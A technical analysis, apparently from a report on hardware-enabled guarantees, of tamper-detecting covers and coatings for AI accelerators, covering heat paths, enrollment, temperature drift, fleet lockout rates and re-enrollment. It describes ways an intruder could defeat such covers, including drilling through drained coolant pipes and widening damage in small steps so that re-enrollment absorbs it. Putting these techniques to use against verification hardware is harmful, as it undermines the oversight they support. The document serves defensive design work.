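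Finer tracks may not add many bits. Halving the track width puts four times as many crossings in a node of the same area. If the error in a track's width stays the same in micrometers, each crossing varies half as much, and the whole node varies as much as before. Immler and colleagues, however, expect smaller structures to increase the variation.

Finer tracks make the cover harder to manufacture. Each electrode layer of the 2019 cover contains about 98 meters of 100-micrometer track. A palm-sized sheet with 25-micrometer tracks would contain about 200 meters per layer, and a single break or short makes the cover defective.

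A package also needs finer tracks because it is thin. The 2019 cover lies so far above the circuit board that an attacker needs a drill bit of about 0.5 millimeters to reach the board. If the cover lay 3 millimeters above its target, a 0.2-millimeter bit would be enough. Detecting every hole of that size requires tracks no wider than 67 micrometers, because the hole must span three track widths.

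### Heat through the cover

Almost all the heat of an accelerator leaves through the backs of the dies into a cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it. A cover on top of the dies would lie in this path. The temperature drop across a layer is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the power, t the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A the area through which the heat flows. The bonding layers and polyimide films of the 2019 cover add up to 129 micrometers of polymer. Ordinary polymers conduct about 0.2 watts per meter and kelvin. For 1,000 watts through 1,600 square millimeters, the drop is

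1,000 × 0.000129 / (0.2 × 0.0016) ≈ 400 K

At 1,800 watts, the temperature drop would be about 725 K. If the coolant enters at 40 °C and the dies must stay below about 100 °C, the drop along the whole path from die to coolant can be only about 60 K. The 725 K estimate ignores the copper layers, which add almost nothing, and the hot spots on a real die, which make the problem worse.

A polymer with a conductive filler might reach 1 watt per meter-kelvin, but the temperature drop would still be about 80 K. A thick metal heat spreader under the cover could distribute the heat over the full 100 by 100 millimeters, but with ordinary polymer the drop would still be 65 K, more than the whole budget. To keep the drop below 10 K directly over the dies, the polymer could be only about 3 micrometers thick, less than a third the thickness of one of the polyimide films.

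The Philips coating is much thinner, at 6 micrometers. It would cause a temperature drop of about 19 K if it conducted heat as badly as a polymer. It probably conducts better, because it is a mineral layer with hard ceramic particles. At 1 watt per meter-kelvin, the drop would be about 4 K, which a cooling system could compensate for.

A polymer cover therefore can't lie between the compute dies and the cooler. The memory stacks need cooling too, so the cover can't go over any part of the interposer. That leaves a frame around the interposer on top of the package, about 16 millimeters wide and about 5,300 square millimeters in area. The frame has room for about 35 nodes of the 2019 size, and an attacker could lift off the cold plate and reach the dies without touching a cover there.

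However, the cover can go outside the cooler, because the coolant has already carried the heat away there. Immler and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, leaving room under the cover for a heat sink that also obstructs a drill. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* reports that the industry is adopting microchannel lids, in which the package's own lid contains the coolant channels. These lids could make enclosing the package easier, since they replace both the heat spreader and the cold plate and the cover could therefore be smaller.

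### Dies that face down

A thin coating lets enough heat through, but it would end up on the wrong side of the die. Tuyls and colleagues read the coating from the chip's top metal layer, the last layer added above the transistors. To assemble an accelerator, the manufacturer flips the die and joins this layer to the interposer with tiny solder bumps. The coating would then lie in the narrow gap between die and interposer, and the bare silicon on the back would face the cooler.

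The sensors take up space that bumps could use. These bumps are typically about 40 micrometers apart, so a Philips sensor of 120 by 120 micrometers would replace about nine. The 58 sensors for a 128-bit key would replace about 520 bumps, out of about 500,000 positions on an 800-square-millimeter die. That loss is acceptable, but the sensors would protect less than one square millimeter. Covering the whole face of the die would take about 55,000 sensors and leave no room for the bumps.

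An attacker is more likely to reach the back, but the sensors can't measure a coating there. The electric field of a comb sensor extends only about as far as the gap between its teeth, and the die is much thicker than that. A designer would have to put electrodes on the back and connect them to the measuring circuit with wires through the silicon. Memory stacks already use such wires to connect their layers, but no published coating PUF does.

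A working coating on the back would be valuable because silicon is transparent to some infrared light, which lets an attacker use laser voltage probing to read signals from the transistors without touching them. Immler and colleagues note that the technique needs a p-n junction, the boundary between two kinds of silicon found in every transistor. So it shouldn't work on a cover's copper tracks, although they say the question is outside their expertise. The Philips coating absorbs infrared light, so an attacker would have to remove some of it first.

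Size is also a problem because the error correction would treat the few sensors damaged by a small hole as noise if 55,000 sensors contributed to one fingerprint. The designer could divide the sensors into about 950 groups of 58, derive a separate part of the key from each group and require all the parts. A hole in one group would then spoil that group's part of the key, but the attacker would have to search for only that part. This could take from about 2³² to 2⁵⁹ guesses by the formula of Tuyls and colleagues, depending on how far the damage spreads.

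### Contacts underneath

Contacts for power, ground and data cover most of the underside of a package. A substrate of 100 by 100 millimeters has room for about 10,000 contacts spaced 1 millimeter apart. A mesh can't pass through them, so it would have to run between them, or between the corresponding copper-filled holes in the circuit board.

This leaves thousands of small gaps. An attacker could drill up through the board along one contact and destroy only that contact. If it is one of several thousand ground contacts, the accelerator will probably run normally without it. With contacts half a millimeter wide, the space between neighbors fits only two 100-micrometer tracks.

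Immler and colleagues avoid the problem by enclosing the whole board between two covers. They also build a vertical protection structure into the board against attacks from the side, and recommend routing all signals on the board's inner layers. A package soldered to a larger board can't be enclosed this way because its contacts have to cross the boundary.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways to protect an accelerator. It omits radio measurement because the space under a package lid is too small for the frequencies that researchers have tested.

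| Arrangement | What it would detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coating on each die | Small holes in the coated side, and removal of the coating | The uncoated side, the interposer's wiring and the lines to memory |
| Cover around package and cold plate | Holes of about 0.3 mm in the top and sides, including holes made while the device was off | Coolant pipes and the contacts underneath |
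| Cover around the whole board | The same, on both sides of the board | Coolant hoses, data connectors and power connections |
| Impedance sensing | Lasting changes to the power supply network | Light, plastic tools, probes on data lines and probes already removed |

**Coating each die** is the only arrangement that might detect holes much smaller than 0.3 millimeters. It would need the most new development, because the sensors must move to the back of the die and the chip designer must build them in from the start. Memory makers would have to coat their stacks as well. Even then, someone could probe the interposer's wiring between the dies, unless the accelerator encrypted its memory traffic.

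**Cover around package and cold plate.** A cover over the top and sides of a box 110 millimeters square and 25 millimeters high has an area of about 23,000 square millimeters, somewhat more than the 2019 top cover. The cold plate also puts a thick piece of metal between the cover and the dies. If 1,806 differential nodes were spread over this area, each would have about 160 crossings and give 2.5 bits with drift. This is still less than three, so this cover would also need finer tracks.

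The coolant pipes are the weak point on top. An attacker could drain the coolant while the device is off, reach in through a pipe and drill through the floor of the cold plate to the back of a die. The designer could use narrow, bent pipes and extend the mesh along them, but nobody has published a test of this design.

The layout of the cold plates also affects what the cover must enclose. According to the investor newsletter Global Semi Research, Nvidia's GB200 trays used two large cold plates, GB300 trays used six small ones, and Rubin trays return to a large plate. Separate plates suit a cover around each package, but they need more pipe connections, which add places that can leak. If the whole tray shares a plate, the cover has to enclose everything under it. With either layout, a technician can't replace a leaking or clogged plate without breaking the seal.

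The greatest advantage of a cover around the board is space. A board of 200 by 300 millimeters, for example, has 120,000 square millimeters on its two sides. With 100-micrometer tracks, the mesh of 1,806 differential nodes would have about 830 crossings per node and give about 3.6 bits with drift. It could therefore reach the minimum number of cells with 2019 manufacturing technology, though each electrode layer would contain 600 meters of track. The contacts under the packages are no longer a problem because they lie inside the boundary.

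However, the openings are larger. A bill of materials for Nvidia's Vera Rubin trays by the research firm SemiAnalysis includes cold plates, coolant manifolds, quick-disconnect couplings, and separate connectors between boards and to the backplane. Many of these parts would have to pass through the cover or lie outside it. The accelerator must encrypt any data that leaves through the connectors.

A larger boundary also contains more parts that can fail. A Vera Rubin board carries a processor, eight memory modules and two accelerators, so one faulty memory module could force the operator to open an enclosure around two working accelerators. A rack has 72 accelerator packages, according to notes by Lockwood, so it would need 36 such enclosures.

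Impedance sensing needs no cover, has no openings and adds nothing to the heat path, so it is the easiest option to add to a new chip. It produces no key, so it could at most supplement a cover, where it might detect a tool that has entered through a pipe opening and touched a power line.

Only the two covers surround the memory and its connections, so only they can protect model weights. Protecting a signing key would require covering a much smaller area. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose could be a separate low-power chip, mounted face up with a Philips-style coating over its sensors. The 58 sensors would easily fit on it, and the chip would produce too little heat for the coating's effect on cooling to matter. Its back would still need protection. An attacker could also leave the chip intact and tamper with the lines that carry information to it about what the compute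 dies are doing, and it would then sign false reports with a genuine key.

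## Enrollment, power-up checks and aging over a chip's service life

A cover must produce the same key when the accelerator leaves the factory and at every power-up until the operator scraps it, perhaps five years later. The example in this section is an accelerator board with a capacitive cover on both sides, the arrangement that came closest to the required number of nodes.

### The first measurement

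The factory mounts the covers, checks every electrode for breaks and shorts, and fills the gaps with potting resin. It should enroll the device only after the resin has hardened and the parts have settled, because mechanical stress in the copper changes the readings. Moeskops and colleagues gave similar advice for their glitter-filled resin.

Tuyls and colleagues specify enrollment at a fixed reference temperature. In their scheme, the chip uses the key from its coating as a private key, computes the matching public key and outputs it with the helper data. The enroller, normally the manufacturer, signs both, and the chip stores the signatures with the helper data.

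The private key never leaves the chip in this version. If the designer prefers a symmetric key, the chip has to output it to the enroller once, and the manufacturer then destroys the output circuit. This may be acceptable for a smart card, but in a scheme for verifying AI chips, the manufacturer could use the keys to forge reports from every accelerator it had made.

Anyone who relies on the key also has to trust how it was enrolled at the factory. A dishonest enroller could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and register it as an accelerator's, so that no enclosure protects the key. The enroller could also leave a probe under the cover before the first measurement. The probe would then be part of the enrolled fingerprint, and later measurements would not reveal it.

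Verifiers need a table of the devices' public keys, which the manufacturer would normally supply. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. A key that appears in only one table is suspicious. The comparison can't reveal a hidden probe, so the monitors also have to watch the assembly.

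### What a valid signature tells a remote verifier

Once the device has reconstructed its key at power-up, a verifier can ask it to sign a fresh random number. If the signature is valid under the public key in the enrollment table, the verifier knows that whoever answered holds the enrolled private key.

To conclude that the cover is intact, the verifier has to assume that the enrollment was honest, that nobody has extracted the key, and that any intrusion since enrollment would have spoiled the fingerprint or triggered the alarm. The signature also cannot reveal holes too small for the mesh to detect.

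A device's signed statement doesn't show when the device last measured its cover. A device that has run for eight months reconstructed its key eight months ago and has relied on its alarm since. The statement could therefore include the number of power-ups, the time of the latest check and the number of nodes the error-correcting code had to correct. A slow rise in this count of corrected nodes would warn of aging before the device locks itself out, and a sudden jump would justify an inspection. The device should encrypt the count for the verifier, because an intruder could use it to judge how well they had repaired the cover.

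### What an inspector can check from outside

An inspector who visits the data center doesn't have to trust the electronics inside the cover, but can't repeat their measurement because the grounded shield blocks capacitance measurements from outside. If the device instead sent its readings to a connector, anyone with the inspector's records would have the key.

The inspector therefore has to compare something that isn't secret. Immler and colleagues suggest looking for damage and for differences in the mix of particles in the potting resin. This is meant to catch someone who opens a unit, changes a chip and closes it again with new resin. The factory could photograph the resin at enrollment for this comparison.

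X-ray images could also serve as a record. Images of the 2019 cover showed a hole but not the capacitances, so an inspector could probably keep such images without being able to compute the key, though better equipment might change this.

On chips with a particle coating, electrodes placed on top of the coating measure different values from the sensors below it, so the factory could record the outer values as a separate, public fingerprint. Checking that fingerprint years later would require placing the electrodes in almost exactly the same position, and nobody has published a test of this.

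### Temperature tests on the 2019 cover

Immler and colleagues temperature-cycled one measuring board and three top covers in a climate chamber, from +20 °C down to −20 °C, up to +60 °C and back to room temperature. They left the covers unpotted so they could swap them on the same board.

The absolute capacitances followed the temperature so closely that the researchers suggest using them as a rough thermometer. The differences between neighboring nodes changed much less. Nodes with large differences generally drifted more than nodes with small ones.

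After the usual correction, the largest remaining drift in a group of 16 nodes that the researchers considered representative was below 1.7 femtofarads. They widened the quantization intervals to allow for it:

interval width = 2 × 3.29 × (noise) + 2 × (remaining drift)

With ten readings the noise is about 0.5 femtofarads, so the width is 3.4 + 3.4 = 6.8 femtofarads. Rounding this gives the 40 intervals used in the drilling tests.

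*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* reports much larger shifts, 9 femtofarads for most nodes, with a maximum of 20. These come from the same temperature data, but for the whole cover. The table applies the formula for the interval width to these values.

| Remaining drift (fF) | Where the value comes from | Interval width (fF) | Bits per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No allowance for drift | 3.4 | 5.2 |
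| 1.7 | One group of 16 nodes, 2019 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 5.3 | A worse case that the 2019 paper considers | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| 9 | Limit for most nodes, 2022 | 22 | 2.5 |
| 20 | Largest shift, 2022 | 43 | 1.5 |

The 2019 estimate that temperature spoils fewer than three to five nodes fits the later analysis only if few nodes drifted by more than half an interval, or 3.3 femtofarads. The 2022 paper gives the outer limits of the drift but not how many nodes exceeded 3.3 femtofarads. In any case, the drift in one group of 16 nodes is a poor guide to the drift across the whole cover.

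With wider intervals, damage also has to be larger to be detected. A change of 3.4 femtofarads in a node's value is enough to move it into the wrong interval when the intervals are 6.8 femtofarads wide, but the change has to exceed 21 femtofarads when they are 43 femtofarads wide.

### Compensating for drift

Maringer and Hiller write that a device can remove many predictable effects with a linear or higher-order fit. For this, the factory would measure the cover at several temperatures and store how the readings change. If a node reads 60 femtofarads at 20 °C and 64 at 60 °C, it drifts by 0.1 femtofarads per degree. At 45 °C, the device would subtract 2.5 femtofarads from the reading before quantization.

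Storing a separate slope for every node could weaken the key, because nodes with large values tend to drift more and a public list of slopes would show which nodes those are. A single factor for the whole cover would reveal nothing about individual nodes, and the device could obtain it from a fixed reference capacitor on the board. The Philips chip similarly divided each reading by that of a reference sensor.

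The temperature at enrollment also affects how many bits each node provides. If drift is roughly linear and the cover works between 20 and 60 °C, enrolling it at 40 °C rather than at either extreme halves the largest shift, from 20 to 10 femtofarads. The formula then gives 2.4 bits per node instead of 1.5.

An intruder can exploit the error correction that allows for temperature changes. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to restart a damaged device at its enrollment temperature, where drift uses none of the error correction and all of it is available to correct errors caused by the damage. A device that measures its own temperature could accept fewer corrections near the enrollment temperature, but this would not stop a search on another computer.

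### Heat, humidity and the measuring electronics

To simulate aging, Immler and colleagues dried covers at 110 °C and less than 10% relative humidity, exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity, and dried them again. They repeated this several times and measured the covers after each step. Most capacitances returned to within 0.4 femtofarads of their enrolled values, far less than the width of an interval.

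The exceptions were nodes in the flaps. No potting or conformal coating held the flaps in place during the test, so the material could expand and strain the copper. The researchers attribute the problem to this unfinished assembly. That is plausible, but nobody has published the same test on a finished unit, and potting resin would add its own stresses.

The test is difficult to translate into years of service. Engineers often estimate how much heat speeds up aging with the Arrhenius formula:

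acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the service temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. E is the activation energy of the aging process, and k is Boltzmann's constant. With an E of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, a cover ages about 16 times faster at 90 °C than at 50 °C, so about 16 weeks of testing would reproduce five years of service. Humidity shortens the test. Immler and colleagues don't give the length of their steps, and the right value of E for this material is unknown.

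The researchers left the measuring electronics out of the aging test because they planned to replace them with a dedicated chip. Much of their measurement method is digital, and they expect that part to be insensitive to aging, but the signal first passes through analog amplifiers. If an amplifier's gain changes by 2%, the measured capacitance of a 60-femtofarad node shifts by 1.2 femtofarads, more than a third of the 3.3-femtofarad margin on either side.

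Two boards' readings of the same covers had a reported correlation close to 1. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the correlation would be just as high if one board read every value 5% too high.

### Temperatures in a data center

Nobody has published temperatures for such a cover on an AI accelerator. As a rough estimate, the cover might be at 20 °C before a cold start and between 40 and 60 °C in operation. Coolant enters at 40 °C in the heat calculation for the package, and memory modules and voltage regulators warm the air inside a closed enclosure further.

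On a cold start, the device reconstructs its key before the board warms up, and the running alarm then compares each node with its value at power-up. If most nodes can drift by up to 9 femtofarads as the board warms, and a few by 20, an alarm with a limit of 3.3 femtofarads would erase the keys of an undamaged device during its first hour of work. The designer has to compensate for temperature here as well, or set wider limits that let a slow intruder change the capacitance more before the alarm triggers.

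After a crash, the device has to reconstruct its key while it is still hot, when its readings are farthest from a reference taken at 20 °C. A design that works when the device starts cool may therefore fail on a quick restart.

A device started once a day goes through about 1,800 temperature cycles in five years, but the chamber test included only one. Copper that bends slightly in every cycle can crack, and some of the 2019 covers probably had tiny cracks in their flaps before any aging. Covers can also be exposed to temperatures outside the tested range in transit. According to Garb and colleagues, HP's Atalla module reports temperature tampering only below −20 °C or above 100 °C. They conclude that a cover for such a module must work beyond the tested range.

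### False lockouts in a large fleet

The usual design targets of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ for a failed reconstruction look different across a whole fleet. For 100,000 accelerators that each start once a day for five years, the number of reconstructions is

100,000 × 365 × 5 ≈ 180 million

At 10⁻⁶ this gives about 180 false lockouts, and at 10⁻⁹ it gives 0.18. The table also includes a fleet that restarts monthly and one that restarts 8.6 times a day. Meta's training run on 16,000 accelerators was interrupted at that second rate, though few of those interruptions would have involved switching the power off.

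| Restarts per accelerator | Reconstructions in five years | Lockouts at 10⁻⁶ | Lockouts at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 6 million | 6 | 0.006 |
| One a day | 180 million | 180 | 0.2 |
| 8.6 a day | 1.6 billion | 1,600 | 1.6 |

The financial loss at 10⁻⁶ would be tolerable. If 180 accelerators at $30,000 each became useless, the operator would lose $5.4 million from a fleet worth $3 billion. But a verifier would see about three lockouts a month that look exactly like tampering. Each one would need an inspection, because an owner who had opened an accelerator could otherwise claim that the weather caused the lockout.

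A second attempt would eliminate almost all failures that random noise causes, because the probability of two in a row is 10⁻¹². The device could lock itself after three failed attempts, counting them in memory that survives a power cut. This would give an intruder with a probe up to three readings of the damaged fingerprint instead of one.

Retrying doesn't help when drift is the cause, because the readings will be just as wrong a second later. Drift also affects many devices at once. If a batch of covers ages badly and 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators moves out of tolerance in the fourth summer, 100 accelerators fail within weeks.

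Manufacturers can test for noise before delivery. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, they need about three million reconstructions without a failure. At 0.38 seconds each, one device could do this in 13 days. For 10⁻⁹ they need three billion, which would take a thousand devices 13 days. Neither test measures how five years of heat affect the cover.

### Re-enrollment as the answer to aging

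Immler and colleagues write that an aged device can always be re-enrolled in the field. The device measures its cover again, computes new helper data and uses the new values as its reference. Garb and colleagues chose a key-generation scheme that makes this easy. In their scheme, as on the Philips chip, the fingerprint only hides a random key, so a device can get a new key with the same cover. They give the example of a second enrollment after transport.

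Re-enrollment can make damage part of the reference. If someone drills through the cover during shipping, the device loses its old key at the next power-up. But if it is allowed to re-enroll, it uses the cover with the hole in it as the new reference. From then on it starts normally, and its signatures are valid if the verifier accepts its new public key.

If the cover protects model weights, a thief gains little from this, because weights encrypted under the old key remain unreadable. But a verifier who relies on the cover to learn whether the owner has opened the accelerator can no longer tell.

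Allowing a device to re-enroll only if it has just reconstructed its old key stops an intruder who makes one large hole, but an intruder can get around this rule by working in small steps. In the toy device with four sensors, sensor B was enrolled at 47, and the device locked when a drill lowered that reading to 8. The error correction could repair one sensor that was off by one interval. The table shows what happens if the device updates its reference after every successful start.

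| Start | Reference for B | Public offset | New reading | Interval after offset | Enrolled interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | −2 | 36 | 3 | 4 | Corrected, reference becomes 36 |
| 2 | 36 | −1 | 26 | 2 | 3 | Corrected, reference becomes 26 |
| 3 | 26 | −1 | 16 | 1 | 2 | Corrected, reference becomes 16 |
| 4 | 16 | −1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | Corrected, reference becomes 8 |

After four starts, B is at 8 and the device has never failed. This would be harder on a real mesh because cutting a track changes many nodes abruptly, and the check for broken tracks also detects the cut. An intruder would have to widen the damage gradually or repair each track before the next start.

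The old key must also stay secret after the device stops using it. The helper data combines the fingerprint with the expanded key, so anyone who learns a retired expanded key can remove it from the old helper data and recover the old fingerprint. Because the fingerprint will have changed only slightly, they could use the old one to work out the current key.

### Who approves the new reference

**Signed re-enrollment.** In the Philips scheme, a chip accepts only helper data signed by the enroller, so it can't replace its own reference without the enroller's approval. The same rule would suit an accelerator. While its old key still works, the device uses that key to sign its new public key and helper data, and the enroller checks the signature and adds its own. The device also needs a version number in protected memory, or an intruder could restore older helper data whose signature is still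 valid.

This works only before the device fails, so the operator would have to schedule it, perhaps once a year. It also relies heavily on one signing key. Anyone who steals that key, or can order the manufacturer to use it, can approve any damaged cover. The enroller sees only a remote message, so its best evidence that the cover is intact is the old key.

**Slow updating.** A device that adjusts its reference slightly at every start needs no outside approval and could follow seasonal changes, but it is also the most exposed to the attack in the table. Staat and colleagues had a similar concern about updating their radio reference.

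The device could reduce the risk by keeping its original readings, encrypted under its own key, and refusing any update that moves a node more than a fixed limit away from them. With a limit of 15 in the toy example, it would refuse the second update, because 26 is 21 below the original 47. It could also check the pattern of changes, since aging should move many nodes a little, while a hole moves one row and one column a lot. However, someone would still have to approve a cover that ages beyond the limit.

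**Witnesses.** Inspectors from both sides could attend the new measurement, compare the resin and X-ray images with the factory's records, and add the new public key to their own tables. Of these methods, only this one can distinguish an aged cover from a damaged one after the old key has failed.

Witnessed inspection takes too much labor for routine use. If two inspectors spend half an hour on each device, a fleet of 100,000 takes 100,000 working hours, or about 55 person-years. Examining only the 180 devices that lock themselves out would take 180 hours over five years. A sensible arrangement would therefore use signed re-enrollment with a drift limit for devices that still work, and witnessed inspection for those that don't.

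### Repair, new cooling and resale

Immler and colleagues write that not even the legitimate owner can service the parts inside the Fraunhofer cover. To replace a failed memory module, a technician must therefore destroy the cover, fit a new one and enroll it, and the device loses everything it had encrypted under the old key.

An enclosure gives no protection while it is open for repair, so the verifier has to treat the repair as a second assembly, with witnesses and a new public key. If 2% of a fleet of 50,000 boards need repair each year, that is 1,000 openings a year, and an operator might prefer to scrap many of those boards.

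A change in cooling shifts a cover's readings even if nobody touches the cover. For example, raising a data center's coolant temperature from 25 to 40 °C to save energy warms every cover inside it. The operator should announce such a change beforehand and re-enroll the devices step by step while their keys still work. Replacing a cold plate under the cover counts as a repair.

A buyer of a used accelerator wants to know that the previous owner hasn't opened it. The buyer can send the device a random number, check the signature it returns against the published tables, and ask the verifier for its history of re-enrollments and repairs. A board that has had three new covers deserves a closer look. The seller erases its own data and keys, but the cover's key stays with the device, and the buyer can't tell from the signature whether the seller extracted that key earlier.

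### Months without power

Accelerators may spend weeks in transit and months in a warehouse. Nothing measures the cover during that time, and the verifier learns of an intrusion only if the device is switched on again. A device that re-enrolls on arrival must first reconstruct its factory key, because otherwise nothing checks whether it was tampered with on the way.

The owner also decides when a device is powered off. Spare accelerators in a warehouse would send none of the regular "all OK" signals that Petrie and Aarne suggest. The verifier could accept declared periods of storage if the devices are in a sealed room with cameras, and require a signature from each one as soon as it returns to service. Devices stored elsewhere would have to be switched on at regular intervals. Monthly checks, for example, would limit an intruder to a month of undisturbed work.

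An attacker can also cut the power to a running device, which holds its keys in working memory and needs time to erase them. Immler and colleagues therefore assume that a complete product has a small energy reserve inside the cover, enough to finish the erasure. Their cover design does not include this reserve.

The accelerator's cover still works at the end of its service life, so the device can still reconstruct its key. Deleting the helper data does not safely retire it, because someone may have copied that data years earlier. The operator should destroy the cover and the chips together in front of a witness, and the verifier should then remove the public key from its tables. If the owner only reports the device as scrapped, it could keep running where nobody asks for signatures.
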